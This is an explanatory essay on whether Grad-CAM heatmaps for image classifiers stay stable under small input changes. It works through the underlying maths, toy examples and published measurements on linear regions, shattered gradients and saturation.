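# Are Grad-CAM explanations robust to small changes in the input, and when do local gradients mislead?

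## What is a Grad-CAM map, and how is it computed?

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is a method for explaining the output of a neural network that classifies images. A user supplies an image and a class, such as "tiger cat", and gets a heatmap whose bright areas mark the parts of the image that contribute to the network's score for that class. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced the method in *Grad-CAM*. It doesn't require retraining or changing the network, and computing a map takes only one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

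People mostly use Grad-CAM to check whether a classifier relies on relevant features. Selvaraju and colleagues, for example, trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search engine, and the maps highlighted faces and hair. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added images of male nurses and female doctors to the training set, test accuracy rose from 82% to 90%.

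A diagnosis like that is only as reliable as the map it is based on. Grad-CAM relies on a gradient, which describes a function only at a single point. The usual objection is that, because deep networks are not linear, an invisible change to the image might produce a completely different map. Whether that follows depends on where the gradient enters the calculation.

### Feature maps, class scores and gradients

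A convolutional network processes an image in layers. Each convolutional layer has a set of filters, which are small grids of numbers learned during training. The layer slides each filter across its input, and at every position it multiplies the filter's numbers by the values underneath and adds up the products. These sums, called activations, form one grid per filter, the *feature map*, written A^k for filter k. A high activation means the pattern the filter responds to is present at that position. Filters in early layers respond to patterns such as edges and patches of colour, while those in later layers respond to larger structures such as parts of objects.

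After a convolution, the network usually applies ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without some nonlinear step like this, the layers would together form a single linear function, and its gradient would be the same for every input. Pooling steps between the layers shrink the grids, so the late feature maps are coarse. In VGG-16, a standard network in this literature, an image of 224 × 224 pixels ends up as 512 feature maps of 14 × 14 cells.

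The remaining layers turn the feature maps into one number per class, the *class score* or logit, y. Softmax then converts the scores into probabilities, but Grad-CAM uses the score before that conversion. The *head* is the part of the network between the layer that Grad-CAM uses and the class score. If that layer is the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, the head consists of a pooling step and three fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input.

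The gradient of the score with respect to the feature maps is a list of rates, one for each cell of each map. If the rate for a cell is 0.5, then raising that cell's activation by 0.01, with everything else fixed, raises the score by about 0.005. Backpropagation, which also computes gradients during training, computes all the rates in one pass backward from the score.

### From gradients to a heatmap

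The user first picks a convolutional layer, normally the last. Selvaraju and colleagues argue that the last convolutional layers offer the best compromise between recognising meaningful parts of objects and keeping track of where those parts are, since fully connected layers lose the spatial information. They found that the maps localised the object progressively worse as they moved to earlier layers.

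The network then processes the image, and backpropagation carries the gradient of the chosen class's score down to the chosen layer and stops there. Each feature map now has a grid of gradients of its own size. Grad-CAM averages that grid into a single number, the *channel weight*:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂y/∂A^k_ij

Here i and j index the positions in the map, and Z is the number of positions (196 for a 14 × 14 grid). A positive α_k means that increasing pattern k evenly across the image would raise the score. The averaging discards where the gradient was large, so all location information in the finished heatmap comes from the feature maps.

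Next, Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map by its channel weight, adds the results cell by cell, and sets negative totals to zero:

L = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k)

This last ReLU sets cells with a negative total to zero because they probably belong to other classes. When Selvaraju and colleagues used the maps to draw boxes around objects in ImageNet photographs, leaving out the ReLU raised the error rate from 59.65% to 74.98%. Using the maximum of the gradients instead of their average hardly changed the error (59.96%).

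To display L, software enlarges it from the size of the feature maps to the size of the image, typically by bilinear interpolation, which fills in each new pixel with a weighted average of the nearest cells. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* also lists rescaling the values to the range from 0 to 1 before overlaying the heatmap on the photograph in colour. Rescaling removes the absolute size of the values, so a map that peaks at 0.01 can look identical to one that peaks at 10.

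Many later variants keep the weighted sum but compute α_k differently. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers on this family of methods.

### CAM, the older method

The family takes its name from class activation mapping, or CAM, which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) described in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. CAM works only for networks with a very simple head. The head averages each feature map over all positions (global average pooling), multiplies each average by a weight w_k that the network learned for the class, and adds up the products:

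y = Σ_k w_k · (1/Z) Σ_ij A^k_ij

There is nothing here except addition and multiplication by constants, so one can swap the two sums:

y = (1/Z) Σ_ij (Σ_k w_k A^k_ij)

The bracket holds one number per position, and those numbers are the CAM heatmap. The cells of the map add up to the score, up to the factor 1/Z and a constant bias term that Zhou and colleagues set to zero. The heatmap therefore breaks the score down completely by position, with no approximation above the last convolutional layer.

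CAM works only on networks with this kind of head. To get one, Zhou and colleagues replaced the fully connected layers of standard networks such as AlexNet and VGG with average pooling and retrained them, which in most cases lowered classification performance by 1–2%. Grad-CAM removes this requirement because it can compute channel weights for any head that gradients can pass through. On a network that already has CAM's head, the derivative of y with respect to each cell of feature map k is w_k/Z, so the average over all Z cells is α_k = w_k/Z. These are CAM's weights up to the constant factor 1/Z, which disappears when the map is rescaled. Apart from the final ReLU, CAM is the special case of Grad-CAM in which the head is linear.

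For any other head the channel weight is not a stored parameter of the network. It is a property of the head at one image. Selvaraju and colleagues are open about this and call α_k a "partial linearization" of the network downstream of the feature maps. In the journal version of the paper Selvaraju and colleagues spell out why: backpropagation multiplies the head's weight matrices by the derivatives of its activation functions, layer after layer, and the product is a linear function that stands in for the head. This is a *local linear approximation*, the straight-line prediction that the gradient at one point gives. If the feature maps change by small amounts ΔA^k_ij, the predicted change in the score is

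Δy ≈ Σ_k Σ_ij (∂y/∂A^k_ij) · ΔA^k_ij

The linearization is partial because it covers only the head. Everything below the chosen layer enters the map as the activations the network computed for this image, non-linearities included. Other methods carry the gradient all the way down to the pixels, so the objection about local gradients in those methods needs further argument before it applies to Grad-CAM.

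### A worked example

Suppose the last convolutional layer has two feature maps, each with a left and a right cell. For some image, the activations are A^1 = (4, 0) and A^2 = (0, 3.96), so pattern 1 is strong on the left and pattern 2 is almost as strong on the right. The head averages each map and adds the averages.

The averages are 2 and 1.98, so the score is 3.98. Raising any single cell by a small amount raises the average of its map by half that amount, and the score by the same. Every gradient is therefore 1/2, and so are both channel weights. The map is

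½ · (4, 0) + ½ · (0, 3.96) = (2, 1.98)

No cell is negative, so the ReLU changes nothing. The two cells add up to 3.98, the full score, as they should with a CAM-type head. The weights don't depend on the activations, so any other image would also give 1/2 and 1/2.

The way a Grad-CAM map is scaled for display can change what it appears to show. Dividing the two-cell map (2, 1.98) by its largest value gives (1, 0.99), so the cells look almost equally bright. Another common method subtracts the smallest value first, which gives (1, 0), so one cell is bright and the other dark. The two methods mostly agree on real images because the ReLU tends to leave some cells at exactly zero, but when no cell is zero, subtracting the smallest value can stretch a 1% difference across the full brightness range.

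### Stability and faithfulness

The objection about gradients runs together two properties that are worth keeping apart.

A map is *stable* if it changes little when the input changes little and the prediction stays the same. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical taxonomy of explanation methods, describes one common measure of stability, max-sensitivity, which is the largest change in the explanation caused by any perturbation of the input up to some size r. The choice of measure matters even in the two-cell example. If the activation of 4 drops to 3.9, the map goes from (2, 1.98) to (1.95, 1.98). No value changes by more than 0.05, so the map is stable when measured by the size of the change. But the brightest cell is now the right one, so a user who looks only for the peak would report that the explanation had flipped.

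*Faithfulness* is the property that a map marks what the network actually used for its output. In the example, setting the left cells of both feature maps to zero lowers the score by 2, and setting the right cells to zero lowers it by 1.98. These are exactly the values in the map, so as an account of what the head did with the feature maps it is perfectly faithful. The corresponding general measure is infidelity. For an explanation φ of a function f at input x, and a random change I to the input, it is the average of

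(I · φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²

which is the squared gap between the change in output that the explanation predicts and the change that happens. Lower is better.

Faithfulness also differs from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) draws this distinction for language-processing systems, and it applies to heatmaps too. In an example from *Saliency Maps*, VGG-16 classified a photograph of a dog with a book as "greyhound" with a probability of 35%, and the Grad-CAM map highlighted only the book. The map looks implausible, but we cannot tell from the picture alone whether it is wrong or the network really was relying on the book, because there is no ground truth for what the network used.

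A map can be stable without being faithful. A method that ignored the network and always highlighted the centre of the image would be perfectly stable but useless. *φ-Table* (2025) points to earlier work in which smoothing or robust training made explanations less sensitive without necessarily keeping them faithful. But stability and faithfulness don't have to trade off. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that smoothing an explanation can lower its max-sensitivity and, under certain conditions, leave its infidelity no worse.

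### The test of 2016

Selvaraju and colleagues, who also claimed that Grad-CAM is robust to adversarial images, wrote that an explanation should be faithful to the model "in the vicinity of the input data point". This standard directly addresses the objection about local gradients. To test faithfulness, they needed a reference that does not use gradients, and they chose occlusion maps. To make one, a researcher masks a patch of the image, runs the network again, records how much the class score changes, and repeats this with the patch in every position.

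They then computed the rank correlation between the two kinds of map, which is 1 if both rank all locations in the same order of importance and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Over 2,510 images from the PASCAL 2007 validation set, the correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, which carries gradients back to the pixels and discards the negative ones on the way. It was 0.208 for CAM, but CAM requires a modified and retrained network, so that figure presumably describes a different model.

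The Grad-CAM paper concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than the existing methods, which is a fair ranking for 2016. But a rank correlation of 0.254 is low. Squared, it means that the order of importance in one map accounts for about 6% of the variation in the order in the other. The test also does not quite match the paper's standard, which concerns the immediate vicinity of the image, because masking a patch changes its pixels by a large amount. This arguably makes the test more demanding than the standard, and the positive correlation is then some evidence, if weak, that Grad-CAM's weights carry information beyond the exact point where the gradient was taken.

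The low figure may be partly due to the coarseness of the maps. *NObSP* (2026) includes a metric that perturbs individual pixels. Every CAM-type method scored near zero on it, which the paper attributes to the mismatch between single pixels and a coarse grid. When the perturbation covered contiguous patches, Grad-CAM had the best average of the four methods compared, 0.606 against 0.572 to 0.597 for the others. But coarseness cannot fully explain the 2016 result, because guided backpropagation has full pixel resolution and did worse.

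A larger worry is that the result may depend on the kind of mask. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) ran deletion tests on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. They removed patches in order of their brightness in the explanation and measured the area under the curve of the model's confidence, where a lower area means that the explanation found the important patches sooner. When they replaced patches with black, Grad-CAM scored 0.347, almost the same as the 0.355 for a random order. When they kept the same maps and network but blocked the patches inside the transformer's attention computation, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and the random order 0.512. This was one medical task, with a model that was right only 57% of the time, so the numbers do not transfer to VGG-16 on PASCAL photographs. But they make it hard to rely on a correlation obtained with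 a single kind of mask. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) finds more generally that different measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, so the choice of measure partly determines which explanation ranks higher.

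## How far from a point does its gradient hold?

The objection to gradient-based maps is that a gradient taken at one image is valid only for that image. A derivative is defined as the limit of the change in output divided by the change in input as the change in input shrinks to zero, so two functions can share a gradient at one image and behave completely differently everywhere else.

A gradient is computed at a single point, but it can still predict how the network's output changes nearby. A speedometer also gives a car's speed at a single instant, and that speed predicts the distance covered in the next second very well and in the next hour badly. How far ahead the prediction holds depends on how quickly the driver changes speed. For a network, it depends on curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes as the image changes.

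### The error of a straight-line prediction

Write f(x) for the class score of an image x, treated as a long list of pixel values. Let δ be a change to the image, and ‖δ‖ its length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The first-order Taylor approximation is

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x) · δ

Here ∇f(x) is the gradient. This is the straight-line prediction that Grad-CAM makes for the head, applied to the whole network.

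Now suppose that the gradient changes at a rate of at most β. By definition, then, a step δ moves the gradient by a limited amount:

‖∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ β‖δ‖

A bound on the prediction error takes one more step. Imagine walking from x to x + δ in a straight line. The true change in the score adds up the slopes along the way, while the prediction uses the starting slope throughout. After a fraction t of the walk the gradient has drifted by at most βt‖δ‖, which puts the slope term off by at most βt‖δ‖². The average of t over the whole walk is ½, so

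|f(x + δ) − f(x) − ∇f(x) · δ| ≤ (β/2)‖δ‖²

The function f(x) = x² has gradient 2x, so β = 2. At x = 1.5 the gradient is 3. For a step of 0.1, the predicted change is 0.3 and the true change is 0.31, an error of 0.01. For a step of 1, which is ten times as long, the predicted change is 3 and the true change is 4, so the error is 1, a hundred times as large.

The bound gives a radius around the point within which the gradient is a good approximation. For a step in the direction of the gradient, the error is at most 10% of the predicted change as long as ‖δ‖ is at most 0.2 · ‖∇f(x)‖/β, which is 0.3 in the example. This guaranteed radius is large where the gradient is steep and the curvature is low, and close to zero where the gradient is close to zero.

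The gradient is not guaranteed to be a good guide to distant images. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) examines explanation methods that meet three common requirements: the scores add up to the difference between the output and the output for a baseline input, a feature with no effect gets a score of zero, and the explanation of a sum of functions is the sum of their explanations. For a smooth function, every such method gives the gradient multiplied by the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. Under one further continuity condition, the remainder is at most a constant times (d/2)M, where d is the number of input values and M is the largest curvature anywhere in the space of possible images. This is the Taylor bound applied to the whole space, where the squared distance between two images can be as large as d. A colour image of 224 × 224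 pixels has 150,528 input values, so the bound is useful only if the network is very nearly linear everywhere.

### Linear regions

ReLU networks have no finite β. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 for negative inputs to 1 for positive ones, so a network's gradient can change by a fixed amount over an arbitrarily short distance.

But between the jumps, the gradient does not change. For any image, each ReLU unit is either on or off, and it is linear in both states. As long as no unit switches, the whole network is a single linear function, so the straight-line prediction has zero error. The inputs that share an on/off pattern form a linear region. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) showed that each region is a convex body with flat faces, and that each face lies where one unit switches.

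In a ReLU network, the gradient at an image is exact throughout some ball around it unless the image lies exactly on a face, so the literal claim is false at almost every image. Beyond the face, the gradient is no longer guaranteed to hold. Because the score is continuous, the linear pieces on either side must agree along the face they share, but the slope across it can jump to any value.

A gradient can mislead a user in two ways. It may change abruptly a short distance from the image, so that two photographs that look identical get different explanations. It may also hold over a wide neighbourhood and still be unhelpful, because the user wants to know how much a whole feature, such as a dog's ear, contributed to the score, and the gradient gives only the effect of changing that feature slightly. Most of the measurements concern abrupt change.

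### How close the nearest boundary is

Lee and colleagues found a way to compute the distance from an image to the edge of its region. Let z_j be the input to ReLU unit j. Inside the region z_j is a linear function of the image, so it reaches zero, and the unit switches, at a distance of |z_j|/‖∇z_j‖. A unit with an input of 0.5 and a gradient of length 10 switches at a distance of 0.05. The region ends where the first unit switches:

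margin(x) = min_j |z_j| / ‖∇z_j‖

A single unit with an input near zero is enough to make the margin tiny, and networks have a lot of units.

On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digit images, a four-layer fully connected network with 98% accuracy had a median margin of 0.0006 and a maximum of 0.0091 over 10,000 test images. No two images shared a region. Lee and colleagues also found that, for the median image, changing the most sensitive pixel by 0.0053 was enough to leave the region. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do for this dataset, that is between one and two of the 255 steps from black to white. A recurrent network that identified speakers from recordings had a median margin of 0.00006.

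These numbers are misleading on their own, because a gradient can stay useful far beyond its margin. The margin is only the distance over which the gradient is certain not to change at all. Crossing one face switches one unit, which may hardly change the gradient. Similarly, a polygon with a thousand equal sides and a perimeter of a few metres has a corner every few millimetres, but its direction turns by only 0.36 degrees at each corner, so it is close enough to a circle for most purposes.

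Large regions have drawbacks too. Lee and colleagues trained a version of the digit network to have wider regions, which raised the median margin to about 0.03 but lowered accuracy by one percentage point. Visually similar digits, such as a 1 and a 7, then ended up in the same region. Two images in the same region have identical gradients for every class score, so a plain gradient map of either image cannot show why the network classified one as a 1 and the other as a 7.

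### How fast gradients change between nearby images

A better test of the objection is to compare gradients at two images that look the same. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) published the best-known example in *SmoothGrad*, which proposed averaging gradients over noisy copies of an image. They added one draw of random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.01, to a photograph. They then moved in a straight line from the original to the noisy version, tracking the derivatives of the class score with respect to the red, green and blue values of one pixel. The two end images look identical to a person, and the network classified every image on the line correctly, but the derivatives varied widely relative to the largest entry of the gradient at each point.

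A change that looks small can still be large by the distance used in the Taylor bound. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 on each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit has a length of about 0.28, more than 400 times the median margin that Lee and colleagues measured. A random direction does not lead straight to the nearest face, but noise this long is likely to cross many faces. The same noise is longer in a large colour photograph because there are more pixels.

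The plot is striking but weak evidence, because it shows only one pixel of one image along one line. It measures derivatives against the largest entry of the gradient, which can itself change along the path, so some of the fluctuation may come from that entry. A map made of many thousands of derivatives could also keep its broad pattern while each derivative fluctuates. Smilkov and colleagues called their explanation a conjecture, gave a plausibility argument for it, and asked for further evidence.

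Lee and colleagues supplied a more systematic measurement, on an 18-layer residual network and 1,024 photographs from the Caltech-256 dataset. With about 270,000 input values per image, exact margins were too expensive to compute. Instead they changed every input value by at most 8/256, about 3% of the brightness range, and added up the absolute differences between the gradient at the changed image and the gradient at the original. For random changes, averaged over 8,000 draws, the total for the median image was 777. They also searched for the worst change with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the best candidates from each round, and there the median was 1,118. (A search that follows the gradient's own slope is impossible here, since that slope is zero inside every region.)

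Random noise produced about 70% of the distortion that a deliberate search found. The true gap is probably wider, because a genetic algorithm searches poorly in 270,000 dimensions. The worst input changes found altered the predicted class for only 42 of the 1,024 images, so the gradient usually changed while the classification did not. But the distortions are absolute sums, so a value of 777 could mean that a typical gradient changed by 5% or by 100%.

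A gradient can also be large without being unstable. If a score rises steeply at a constant rate, a small change to the image can flip the classification while the gradient stays the same. Lee and colleagues make this distinction to separate their problem from that of adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to alter the predicted class.

### Why depth matters

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) offer an explanation of why gradients in deep networks vary so much. Their simplest test network takes and returns a single number, and has 200 ReLU units per layer with random, untrained weights. They computed its derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2.

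With one hidden layer, the derivative is the sum of the output weights of all units that are on. As the input increases, units come on one after another, and each adds its own random weight to the sum. The derivative therefore follows a random walk, and nearby inputs have similar derivatives. With 24 layers, the plot of the derivative looked like white noise, and the derivatives at neighboring grid points, 0.016 apart, were almost unrelated.

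The reason is that a deep network's gradient is a sum over paths. Each path runs from the starting unit through one unit per layer to the output, and it contributes the product of the weights along it, but only if every unit on the path is on. Take two inputs for which half of the units in each layer are on, with a quarter of the units on for both. Of the units that are on for one input, then, only half are on for the other. At every layer half of the remaining shared paths drop out, and after L layers the correlation between the two gradients is

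1/2^L

That is about 0.001 for 10 layers and 0.00000006 for 24.

The correlation falls more slowly with depth in residual networks, because each layer adds its result to its input instead of replacing it. Balduzzi and colleagues derive a correlation of (3/4)^L for a residual network of L layers. With batch normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard mean and spread, the correlation falls only in proportion to 1/√L. For a residual network with batch normalisation and 100 layers, they predict a correlation of 0.1, or 0.7 if the network also shrinks each layer's contribution to a tenth. In a plain network of that depth, the correlation is indistinguishable from zero.

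These formulas assume pairs of inputs whose on/off patterns overlap no more than two series of coin flips would. That may be reasonable for a photograph of a dog and a photograph of a truck, but a photograph and a slightly noisy copy share far more of their active units. The formulas therefore can't be used to work out how quickly a gradient stops holding around an image. In addition, they apply to random weights at the start of training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the effect. The experiments with convolutional networks in the same paper also compare different images, drawn from the CIFAR-10 dataset. Only the plots for the one-number network concern inputs that lie close together.

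The path counting also applies to nearby inputs. If a share c of the units that are on for one input are also on for the other, the same calculation gives a correlation of c^L, where L is the number of layers between the output and the unit where the gradient is taken. With 99% overlap, the correlation is 0.97 over three layers and 0.79 over 24. With 90% overlap, it is 0.73 over three layers and 0.08 over 24. These figures are for untrained networks, but they show that a modest amount of switching can have little effect over a few layers and remove most of the correlation over many. For methods that stop the backward pass partway, as Grad-CAM does, L is smaller than the depth of the whole network.

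Backpropagation computes the derivative correctly, so the noise in a gradient map is a real property of the trained network's function at a very fine scale. Nobody has settled whether that fine structure plays a part in the classification. Smilkov and colleagues left open the possibility that pixels scattered across the image are central to the network's decision, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still describes it as uncertain whether the noise reflects learned features or a limitation of the explanation method.

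### A stable gradient can still mislead

Suppose now that the gradient does not fluctuate at all. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a function of one variable to show what can still go wrong:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) equals x when x is below 1 and stays at 1 from then on. Since x is the only input, it must account for the whole difference between f(0) = 0 and f(2) = 1. But the gradient at 2 is 0, so a map built on it would mark x as irrelevant. This happens because f is saturated at 2, meaning that x has already raised the score and increasing it further has no effect.

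No test with small perturbations would catch the error. The gradient at x = 2 correctly predicts that small changes in x leave the score unchanged, and the straight-line prediction is exact up to the nearest boundary, one unit away. But a user who wants to know how much of the score is due to x is comparing x = 2 with x = 0, a step of −2. For that step, the straight-line prediction is f(0) ≈ 1, but the true value is 0.

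Averaging the gradient over nearby inputs doesn't help either if they all lie above 1, where the gradient is 0. Averaging it over the whole way from 0 to 2 gives ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the correct total. Sundararajan and colleagues built their method, integrated gradients, on this calculation.

Another option is to add curvature to the explanation, as *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) does for language models. One of the paper's examples is the smooth function log(1 + e^u), which is nearly flat for very negative u. At u = −5 its slope is 0.0067, so the straight-line prediction for a step up to u = 0 is an increase of 0.03. The actual increase is 0.69. Adding the second-order term at u = −5 raises the prediction to 0.12, which is still far too low. In the ReLU example the second derivative at 2 is zero, so adding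 curvature there changes nothing, and no other derivative at that saturated point can recover how the function behaves elsewhere.

The same thing can happen to a unit inside a network. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) gives the example of a network that doubles its input, y = 2x, and then caps the result at 1. (The paper writes the cap as a maximum, but its numbers require a minimum.) At x = 1, the hidden unit y is 2, the output is 1, and the gradient of the output with respect to y is 0. Multiplying the gradient by the activation, much as Grad-CAM does, gives y a score of 0 even though the entire output passes through it.

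### Saturation in a trained network

A toy function shows only that saturation is possible. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) looked for it in GoogLeNet, a 22-layer image classifier. They multiplied the pixel values of 30 random ImageNet photographs by a factor that rose from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness) and recorded the probability of the top class. The probability levelled off for every image, in most cases at around 20% of full brightness.

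Softmax must cause some flattening, because at a probability of 0.99, a change in the class score changes the probability by only about a hundredth as much. But the scores before softmax and the activations of the intermediate layers also flattened, so using the raw class score, as Grad-CAM does, removes only part of the problem.

One photograph that Sundararajan and colleagues examined shows a camera, and the network labelled it "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.9938. Most of the pixels with large gradients were to the left of the camera and above it. When the researchers blacked out those areas, the probability rose slightly, to 0.9966. They concluded that the gradient had failed to mark the pixels that mattered. The gradients at full brightness were almost zero everywhere, so the bright pixels in the map were only the largest of very small values, and rescaling the map for display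 hid how small they were.

The brightness curves could also be flat because the network has learned to ignore brightness, as a good classifier should if it is to recognise a camera in a dim photograph. A flat curve means that the pixels' effects add up to about zero when they all brighten together, but the individual effects could still be large. For the camera picture, the researchers also plotted the average size of the pixel gradients, which was nearly zero at full brightness, so the saturation there looks genuine. For the other images, the curves alone are weaker evidence of saturation.

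Sundararajan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that gradients flatten late in training, once the network has learned the important features well and the image lies far from the boundary between classes. If they are right, gradients will tend to be least informative for the images a network classifies most securely, so a stable prediction will not indicate that the gradient behind the map can be trusted.

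## When does the problem with local gradients reach Grad-CAM?

Grad-CAM differentiates only the head, so the problem with local gradients affects it only to the extent that the head is non-linear. How non-linear the head is depends on the architecture and the layer the user picks.

In *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*, Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019) state the objection without this restriction. They discuss Grad-CAM together with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's output for partly masked copies of an image. They argue that both methods replace the real network with a linear approximation, so an invisible change to the image is enough to make either explanation worthless. Their main example is a network they trained to find nodules in chest X-rays. They computed a change to one X-ray that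 was too small to see but completely altered the network's output. The location of the change did not correlate with the area Grad-CAM had highlighted.

That comparison doesn't test stability, because it compares the map of the original X-ray with the noise instead of with the map of the altered X-ray. The noise also changed the output, and a map should change when the output does. But the statement about linearisation deserves attention, and a little algebra shows which networks it applies to.

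### Feature change and gradient change

Leave out the final ReLU for now and write the map as M = Σ_k α_k A^k. A small change to the image turns each feature map A^k into A^k + ΔA^k and each channel weight α_k into α_k + Δα_k. Multiplying out the new map and subtracting the old one gives

ΔM = Σ_k α_k ΔA^k + Σ_k Δα_k A^k + Σ_k Δα_k ΔA^k

The feature change, Σ α_k ΔA^k, is the part of the movement that comes from the activations. The gradient change, Σ Δα_k A^k, is the part that comes from the weights. The remaining term, Σ Δα_k ΔA^k, is small when both the activations and the weights change little.

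If a single feature map has a weight of 0.5 and one of its cells has an activation of 4, the heatmap value at that cell is 2. If a perturbation raises the weight to 0.6 and the activation to 4.2, the heatmap value rises to 2.52. Of that increase, 0.1 comes from the feature change (0.5 × 0.2), 0.4 from the gradient change (0.1 × 4) and 0.02 from the product of the two changes (0.1 × 0.2).

The objection about local gradients applies only to the terms that contain Δα_k. The feature change does not depend on differentiation, since it would be just as large if someone had set the same weights by hand. The gradient change multiplies Δα_k by the whole activation, so even a modest change in a weight matters if the feature map is strongly active.

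Putting the final ReLU back sets negative numbers in M to zero, which never increases the distance between two numbers. Any limit on how far M can move is therefore also a limit for the finished map.

### When the head is linear

In a network with CAM's head, as the comparison with CAM showed, ∂y/∂A^k_ij = w_k/Z. No activation appears in this expression, so the channel weight for a given class is the same for every image. Every Δα_k is zero, and the change in the map reduces to

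ΔM = Σ_k (w_k/Z) ΔA^k

The head is linear, so the backward pass only returns its stored parameters, and the gradient is the same for every image. A linear prediction of the head's output is therefore exact at any distance, and this map can change only if the features change.

This case is common. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) lists ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets as networks with this kind of head. In ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, the last block produces 2,048 feature maps of 7 × 7 cells for an ordinary 224 × 224 image, so every channel weight is w_k/49.

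Draelos and Carin also consider networks in which a single fully connected layer reads the feature maps without averaging them first. The gradient then differs from cell to cell, but each value is one of the layer's fixed weights. Grad-CAM's weights, which average the gradient over each map, are therefore again the same for every image. The averaging can still assign importance to the wrong places, which is a problem of faithfulness.

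With CAM's head, the cells of M also add up to the score, apart from a constant. If a perturbation doesn't change the score, the rest of the map must gain whatever one part loses, but the bright area can still move.

A small change to the image can alter the last feature maps of ResNet-50 because 49 convolutional layers lie between them and the pixels. Adversarial examples show how sensitive those layers can be. The class scores are fixed linear functions of the averaged feature maps, so any change to the image that flips the predicted class must also have changed the feature maps. Woods and colleagues could therefore be right that an invisible change can ruin a ResNet's Grad-CAM map, even if they are wrong about the reason.

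The paper does attribute a second example to linearisation, in which adversarial changes to ImageNet photographs often fell outside the areas that Grad-CAM highlighted. It describes training a ResNet-18 on ImageNet. If the maps came from the last block of a standard ResNet-18, the head was linear, so the mismatch needs another explanation. One possible explanation is that the map marks the areas that produce the current score, whereas the adversarial changes fall where altering pixels would change the output most. Whether the head is linear also matters when repairing an unstable map, because averaging the channel weights over nearby images has no effect if the weights are identical for all of them.

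The choice of layer matters, even within the last block. A ResNet-50 block ends with a convolution, a rescaling step, the addition of the block's input, and a ReLU. The result above holds for the output of that ReLU. If a user attaches Grad-CAM to the convolution instead, the ReLU becomes part of the head, and the gradient at a cell is a constant where the ReLU is on and zero where it is off. The channel weight then equals that constant times the share of the 49 cells that are on. This weight depends only mildly on the image, since switching one cell on or off changes it by 1/49 of its largest possible value.

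### When the head is not linear

The two-cell example from earlier shows how much a non-linear head can change Grad-CAM's explanation. The feature maps are still A^1 = (4, 0) and A^2 = (0, 3.96), but the head now takes the larger of their averages instead of adding them. The averages are 2 and 1.98, so the score is 2.

Raising either cell of A^1 by a small amount raises the score by half that amount, so α_1 = 1/2. If either cell of A^2 rises by a small amount, A^2 still has the smaller average, so the score doesn't change and α_2 = 0. The map is ½ · (4, 0) = (2, 0).

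A tiny change to the image swaps the two strengths, giving A^1 = (3.96, 0) and A^2 = (0, 4). The score is still 2, but the weights are now 0 and 1/2, and the map is (0, 2).

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A^1 | (4, 0) | (3.96, 0) |
| A^2 | (0, 3.96) | (0, 4) |
| Additive head: score | 3.98 | 3.98 |
| Additive head: map | (2, 1.98) | (1.98, 2) |
| Maximum head: score | 2 | 2 |
| Maximum head: map | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |

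No activation changes by more than about 1%, and neither head's score changes. Each cell of the map moves by 0.02 under the additive head, but under the maximum head all the heat jumps from left to right. Almost all of that jump comes from the gradient change, which contributes (−2, 1.98). The feature change contributes (−0.02, 0), and the product of the two changes contributes (0.02, 0.02).

An ordinary ReLU layer can compute the maximum head, because the larger of two numbers a and b equals a + ReLU(b − a). The unusual part of the example is the near tie between the two averages. If they had been 2 and 1, no small perturbation could have switched the head from one to the other, and the map would have been as stable as under the additive head. A non-linear head makes a jump in the map possible, but the image also has to lie close to a switching point, and the switch has to change the gradients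 enough to alter the map.

VGG-16 has a head of this general type. Its last convolutional layer is followed by a max-pooling step, two fully connected layers of 4,096 ReLU units each, and a final linear layer. The pooling step is harmless. It keeps the largest activation in each 2 × 2 window and passes the gradient back only to that cell. If a small perturbation makes a neighbouring cell the largest, the gradient moves to that cell, but its total over the feature map stays the same, and so does the channel weight, which is that total divided by Z.

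The channel weights stay exactly constant as long as none of the 8,192 ReLU units switches, but each switch can make them jump. In VGG-16 a typical switch should change the weights only slightly, because thousands of units contribute to them, unlike in the toy head, where a single switch determined the weights.

The path-counting formula of Balduzzi and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the two layers' combined effect. If 90% of the active units in each layer stay active when the input changes, the gradients before and after the change have a correlation of 0.9², or 0.81. The formula is for untrained networks, so we can't use it to determine how far a trained VGG-16's maps move.

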